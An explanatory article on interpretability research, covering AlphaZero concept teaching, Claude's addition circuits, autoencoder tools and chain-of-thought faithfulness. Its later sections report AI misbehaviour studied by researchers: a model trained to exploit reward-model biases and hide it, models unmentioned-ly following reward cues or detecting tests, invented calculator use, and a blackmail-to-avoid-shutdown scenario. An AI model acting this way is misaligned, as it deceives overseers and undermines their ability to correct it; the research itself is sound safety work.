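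The team then trained 26 ophthalmologists to use these features. Before training, their accuracy did not differ significantly from guessing or from that of 31 people without expertise. Afterwards it was significantly higher (p < 0.001). The effect was very large (d = 2.63), meaning that the average score rose by 2.63 standard deviations. If the standard deviation was five percentage points, for example, the average rose by about 13 points. The effect size doesn't show what accuracy the doctors reached.

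The new photographs confirm that men's and women's eyes differ in the ways the doctors learned, but the network may not use those differences to predict sex. Researchers could test this by editing photographs, for instance by darkening the area around the optic disc, and seeing whether its predictions change. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind such predictions as elusive.

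### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of AlphaZero's representations correspond closely to human chess concepts, although it taught itself chess. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that people did not already have.

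AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search program that explores possible continuations. The researchers used both parts:

1. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. From AlphaZero's games, they selected positions in which the two versions preferred different moves.
2. For each position, they recorded the continuation that the search preferred and several worse ones that branched off at different points.
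3. They looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that separated the preferred continuation from the worse ones.

In its basic form, the last step is the problem

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

z⁺ₜ is the activity in one layer of the network after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activity after t moves of a worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping this sum small leaves most of them at zero, so the concept involves few units. For a plan that prevents something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would satisfy the problem as written, so a working version must also require some minimum difference.

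Suppose one unit has an activity of 3 in the preferred continuation and 1 in the worse one, while a second unit has an activity of 2 in both. Only the first unit's activity differs, so v gives weight to that unit alone.

The team checked the method on concepts people already know. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the study's preprint (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that directions fitted to labelled examples of strategic themes satisfied the inequalities in about 92% of new cases. Strengthening such a direction inside the network could also help it solve more puzzles on that theme. This suggests that the directions affect AlphaZero's play, at least for familiar concepts.

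To find which directions were suitable for teaching, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose the latest version that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained this student on some of the examples, tested it on the rest, and compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

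They then checked whether the remaining concepts were new to people. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and the same number from games between strong human players, through AlphaZero's network. A concept counted as new if the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from the human games, for every number they tried. Another 27.1% failed this test. Together, the two filters left about 17 of every 1,000 concepts.

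A concept can pass the novelty test because it rarely arises in human games, even if some players know it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts may be closely related to familiar ones, but argue that a familiar idea can still be new when it applies in unfamiliar kinds of positions.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The students were four grandmasters who had all held a world championship title. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without a name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

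| Player | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

For the last player, the paper reports an improvement of six percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this average and this mix of gains and losses must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The players may well have improved, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

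In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, so that it could later retreat the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept this one illustrated before being taught it, and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before being taught it, but rejected AlphaZero's move in another afterwards.

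All four players received the same kind of teaching, so the results can't show whether they learned the concepts or just learned to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unusual ideas. A comparison like the one they used for the student network, teaching grandmasters one concept and testing them on another, would help show whether the improvement is specific to what they studied.

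The scoring may also have missed some learning. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

The researchers found it hard to say what the bishop puzzle had in common with other examples of its concept. They describe the concept as a combination of known tactical and strategic ideas, and warn that their description may be incomplete. People may therefore learn to use a representation that researchers can locate but not fully describe. But even after being taught, the four players matched AlphaZero's choice in a combined total of only 24 of 51 puzzles, so they could not have reliably judged whether a surprising move was brilliant or a mistake.

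### New words for a model's concepts

Grandmasters can learn from example positions because they already share a lot of chess knowledge. For language models, Hewitt and colleagues prefer new words, partly because a familiar name can mislead researchers. For example, OpenAI found a unit in a language model that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". A new word would remind people that the model's concept may differ from the human one.

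Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough, since a long description can express almost anything, but they argue that a short new word is easier to use and combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also accept that being able to refer to a concept doesn't guarantee understanding it.

Their method adds a word w to a language model's vocabulary and gives it an embedding E_w, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Training solves

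minimise over E_w: E[L(x, y_c, y_r)]

where x is a prompt containing the new word, y_c is a response that fits its intended meaning, and y_r is one that doesn't. The loss L falls as the model comes to favour y_c over y_r. Only the embedding changes, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves the word out.

Two of the new words convey human concepts to the model. To test the one for variety, the researchers asked Gemma, a Google language model, to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten attempts 69% of the time. Without the word, Gemma kept choosing 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding the number within 100 attempts. With the word in the prompt, its guesses became much more varied.

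Another word works in the opposite direction, showing people what Gemma rates as a good answer. The researchers had Gemma score several of its responses to each prompt, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive answer. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused to give a recipe. On average, Gemma scored its responses to the "good" requests 3.8 out of 5 and its responses to the "not good" requests 3.2.

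This shows that the word affects the model's answers roughly as intended. The experiment didn't test whether people who used the word could predict which answers Gemma would prefer. A person may learn from the examples that Gemma likes effusive language and dislikes refusals, but the word could also stand for a mixture of other preferences.

### Letting the model teach

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should teach people the concepts they use. In agentic interpretability, a model actively helps a person to understand it over a series of exchanges, adapting to what it has inferred about the person's knowledge, as a teacher would. For example, it might explain a chess concept, set a puzzle, and adapt the next one to the player's mistake. This example is hypothetical, and the paper reports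 no teaching experiment.

Kim and colleagues suggest testing a person's understanding of a concept by asking them to predict it in new cases. A function f assigns each pair of input x and output y a value c = f(x, y), such as whether the model would judge y to be a good answer to x. After the lesson, the person predicts c for new examples, and the share of correct predictions measures how well they understand the concept. If nobody can determine c directly, researchers can measure success at a related task, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

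If the answers Gemma rates as good are nearly always longer, a person could score well on the new cases by counting words. Including short answers that it rates as good and long ones that it rates as bad would expose this.

Conversations are hard to compare because each person's questions change what the model teaches. Kim and colleagues suggest using other language models as substitutes for human students during development. This would be cheaper, but a concept may be easier or harder for a model to learn than for a person. The student network in the chess study has the same limitation.

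The proposal also depends on the model cooperating, and even a cooperative model may explain its behaviour incorrectly. Kim and colleagues think methods that inspect a model's internal activity are better suited to high-stakes cases where the model may be deceptive. They suggest combining the two approaches by changing parts of the network while the model explains its behaviour, and checking its explanations against the effects of those changes.

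### When a cue cannot be learned

The chess study used only concepts that had passed a test of teachability, so its results can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. People might still be able to learn the concepts that failed, because the test was whether a network could learn them. For retinal photographs, the researchers could teach only the differences they had managed to identify and measure.

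Better performance also doesn't prove that a person has learned the model's concept. A grandmaster can find AlphaZero's move for a different reason, and a doctor can recognise a man's eye from its vessels while the network relies on something else. To test this, researchers could select male eyes with unusually short vessels and few branches. If the network and the trained doctors both tend to mistake them for women's eyes, they probably share a cue. If only the doctors make this mistake, they have learned a different cue from the network's.

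An overseer who learned to judge large rings of stones exactly as KataGo does would make the same mistakes. Learning to judge them this way would help the overseer predict KataGo's moves, but the overseer would need independent evidence to recognise when those moves were wrong.

The nearest evidence of a cue that people cannot learn comes from the experiment by Malhotra and colleagues, in which participants stayed at chance on a coloured patch or segment even after the researchers had told them what to look for. But the participants had only limited practice. A convincing negative result would require at least the following:

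- Editing the cue changes the model's answers, and the cue still predicts the right answer in new data.
- Suitable learners practise for a long time with feedback, and researchers try several ways of teaching, including examples that exaggerate the cue.
- The same learners succeed with another cue that is equally predictive, which rules out poor teaching or lack of effort.
- Their accuracy on new cases stays close to chance, with enough answers to exclude a small improvement. If a person gets 500 of 1,000 two-choice questions right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 53%.

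Such a result would show that these people could not learn the cue by these methods. Researchers should also test whether the learners can see the difference when two images are side by side. If they can't, software that measures or magnifies the pattern might still let them use it. A doctor doesn't need to judge the total length of a patient's retinal vessels by eye if a program can measure it, but the doctor must then also check the program.

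## How language models compute and what they say about it

Language models may reach answers very differently from people, as Yudkowsky argued, even though they learn mainly by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. Researchers can check for this by tracing how a model computes an answer and comparing the trace with the model's own account.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. They first built a "replacement model", which approximates the activity of Claude's neurons using 30 million features that are easier to read than the neurons. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features activated which others on the way to the answer. They could then test a graph by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself.

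For 36 + 59, the graph showed two paths. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get an estimate near 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. This method never carries a digit, and the estimate only has to be within five of the true sum because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart.

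When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same two paths as before. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation was plausible but not faithful. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through whatever parameter changes improve its predictions.

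People use the cues in this example too. They memorise that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and they often estimate sums, but they don't usually combine the two to get an exact answer. Anyone who knows the method can follow it and predict its mistakes. If the estimate is slightly too far off, the answer should be wrong by exactly ten. Claude's false explanation is poor evidence of dishonesty, because lying requires knowing the truth, and the researchers conclude that Claude has no insight into how it adds.

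The last-digit feature was also active in texts that don't look like sums. In a table of astronomical measurements where earlier periods had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, the model predicted that a period starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Because the feature works in such different settings, it is unlikely to be a shortcut.

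Other traces of Claude's computation look more human. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas as a step toward answering Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, Claude had picked possible final words for a line before writing it. But the researchers chose these examples because their tracing method worked on them, and it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples therefore don't show how often Claude's reasoning resembles people's.

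### Addition on a circle

A network can also develop a method when its training data contain no human explanations. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. They found that the networks represented each number as an angle and added the angles using trigonometric functions.

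On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. Adding 9 and 5 means turning 270 degrees and then another 150, which makes 420. That is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. To combine two angles u and v, the network in effect uses the identity

cos(u + v) = cos u · cos v − sin u · sin v

and a similar one for the sine. It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1 and all others score less.

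Nanda and colleagues used 113 numbers instead of 12. With these numbers spaced in order around a single circle, the answers on either side of the right one would score about 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore adds the scores from several circles, each with a different distance between successive numbers. Answers that are close together on one circle are far apart on another, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

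The method was unexpected, and schools don't teach addition this way, but it uses only concepts that people have, and anyone who knows trigonometry can follow every step. Language models also use circles, even though they learn from human text. Pierucci and colleagues describe an example in calendar arithmetic. Claude's last-digit path is also modular addition, wrapping around at ten, although Lindsey and colleagues describe it as a memorised table.

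### What sparse autoencoders leave out

To study larger models, researchers depend on tools that divide a network's activity into readable parts, usually sparse autoencoders. The replacement model for Claude is a related design. Neither tool reproduces the activity perfectly, and the addition study puts the difference into "error nodes", which the researchers cannot interpret. The study also treats as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step, so its graphs can't show why the model used one part of a prompt and ignored another.

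Some of the features an autoencoder finds may be artifacts of the autoencoder itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists problems including duplicate features and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

An autoencoder can also miss a concept because its training text rarely mentions it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to misbehave. They trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none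 for the idea that connected them, so it would not have shown an auditor their common cause.

### Turning internal activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose a tool that describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two further language models, both made from the one under study:

1. The first receives the activity h at one point in the network and writes a short description of it.
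2. The second receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activity.
3. Training rewards both for making ĥ as close to h as possible.

The score is the share of the variation in activity that survives the translation into text and back:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activity, and E is again the average over the data. Guessing h̄ every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

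In principle, the two models could get a high score by developing a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain many false claims. One correctly identified a text as being about Korean historical records but named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. Training improved the reconstruction but did not reduce the rate of false claims. The researchers could check only claims about the text the model was reading, so they could not measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's reasoning.

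The 20 to 40% of variation that the text does not recover may also matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model might be unable to put some information into words, such as the hidden trigger for a planted behaviour. For the same reason, the descriptions might omit a foreign concept of the kind Pierucci and colleagues imagine, or give only a rough human equivalent.

Despite these faults, the tool helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, descriptions of the model's activity mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that somebody had translated prompts into English for training but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such data. A model trained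 on these pairs could improve its predictions by detecting faint signs of a prompt's original language. The descriptions showed what the model had inferred about the user, but not which pattern in the wording, if any, had led to the inference.

Another case shows that evidence about cues must be interpreted carefully when judging a model's honesty. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, told it to use a calculation tool, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Both the descriptions and a graph of its features indicated that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that more than on the tool. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers interpret these mentions as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, and they found no sign that it had planned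 to deceive anyone.

### The part a model is ready to put into words

A tool that describes internal activity doesn't show whether the model itself could report it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of the activity that makes a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. They measured how a small change in the activity at one layer affects the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

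J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Combining J with the network's output stage gives one direction in the activity for each word in the vocabulary. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general readiness to mention the word. The researchers call the part of the activity described by these directions the J-space.

In the layers where the method worked, about 25 of these word directions were typically active at once. Together they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activity, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. When the researchers isolated the model's representation of a single concept, a median of only 6 to 7% of it lay in the J-space.

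This small part had a large effect on what the model reported. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and the researchers replaced its representation with another item's before the model named it. Swapping only the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the rest, adjusted to the same strength, did so in 5%, and in none when the researchers also stopped the new item from re-entering the J-space. The share of variation that a part accounts for is therefore a poor guide to its importance, so the part that natural language autoencoders fail to recover could also be important.

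Models also use information without making it available in this way. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The language of the text was a cue for all three tasks, but the swap affected only two. An overseer who asks a model which cues it used may therefore get an answer that is right for one task and wrong for another.

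The addition example would make sense if the features for rough size and last digits were mostly outside the J-space, but the two studies examined different models.

People may be able to understand more than a tenth of a language model, because the method covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and many concepts need several. New words of the kind Hewitt and colleagues propose might extend the list. Much of what lies outside the J-space concerns grammar and bookkeeping, which people can describe even if the model doesn't normally mention it. Natural language autoencoders probably recover so much more partly because they can use a whole paragraph to describe such details. The main results come from Anthropic's researchers studying the company's own models. Anthropic has released code for the method, and *J-Space*, a walk-through published on Hugging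 Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### When written reasoning reflects the computation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is the easiest evidence for an overseer to use, because anyone can read it without special tools. It can also be part of the computation that produces the answer, since the model reads its own earlier words when choosing the next ones. Claude's account of its addition could not have contributed to its answer, because it came afterward.

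Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that models rely on their written reasoning. When they removed the most active contents of the J-space, Claude could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on problems that required several unwritten steps fell to near zero. On a set of school mathematics problems, the removal harmed its performance much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. The researchers infer that the written steps held results that Claude would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space.

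Written steps can still be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model calculated the root of 64, as it wrote. For the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, the model claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the third case, the model had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

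Overseers can run a version of this test without looking inside a model. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning about the cosine to reach the new suggestion, but its reasoning about the square root stayed the same. The suggestion was therefore a cue only for the cosine. The method could not show why the model used the suggestion, so the result is not evidence that the model wanted to please the user.

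A cue can also influence an answer without appearing in anything the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited a description of the model's internal activity to turn "reward" into "penalty", converted the change back into activity and added it to the model. This made odd answers more common. The behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

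Signs that a situation is a test are a more important example, because a model that behaves well only when it detects them could behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activity during 16 evaluations. In ten of them, more than 5% of conversations contained descriptions in which the model seemed to recognise a test. In seven of those ten, it never wrote that it suspected one. These rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

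Anthropic's summary describes a more direct experiment, in which Sonnet 4.5 was given an invented scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did so under normal conditions. Its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed these and similar words, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on signs that the scenario was invented, which a real case would lack, much as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model depended on recognising the hospital. The experiment tested only one contrived situation with altered internal activity, so it doesn't establish that the model has a stable goal of avoiding shutdown.

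Written reasoning may also become less useful for oversight in newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had decreased in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a model's behaviour from evidence such as its written reasoning. The decrease is a reason not to rely on one source of evidence, but it doesn't by itself show that the model's cues have become less human or that the model is hiding anything. A model could, for example, write less because it needs fewer written steps.

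### Traits hidden in training data

The signals that matter for a model's behaviour may be invisible even in the text it learns from. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that appear unrelated to it:

1. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls.
2. The teacher produced sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out any that broke a strict format.
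3. They trained a "student", which had started as a copy of the same original model, on these sequences.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal. It now chose owls far more often than before.

Traits also passed from teacher to student through computer code and written reasoning, and from a teacher that had learned to give harmful answers. The researchers could not find the traits by inspecting the data. The transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different original models.

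A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains why. Suppose the two start with the same parameters and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ to them. Let A be a table of how much each output changes with each parameter, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about AΔ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters in the direction AᵀAΔ. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

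Δ · AᵀAΔ = ‖AΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student against the direction of the teacher's change, even if the outputs are only numbers. If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different table, and this is no longer guaranteed.

These signals resemble the faint patterns in the relabelled photographs of Ilyas and colleagues, because in both cases a network learns from data in which people see nothing relevant. But networks of several designs could learn from those photographs, which suggests that the patterns were partly a property of the images. The numbers work mainly between models with a common origin, so they carry little information about owls that an unrelated model or a person could extract. The experiment also does not show that the teacher intended to pass anything on, since the argument applies to any small change in the teacher's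 parameters.

Reading the data more carefully would therefore not protect a developer who trains one model on another's output. Records of which model produced the data, and whether the two models share an origin, would show where traits could pass from one to the other. The developer could then test the new model for the old one's unwanted traits.
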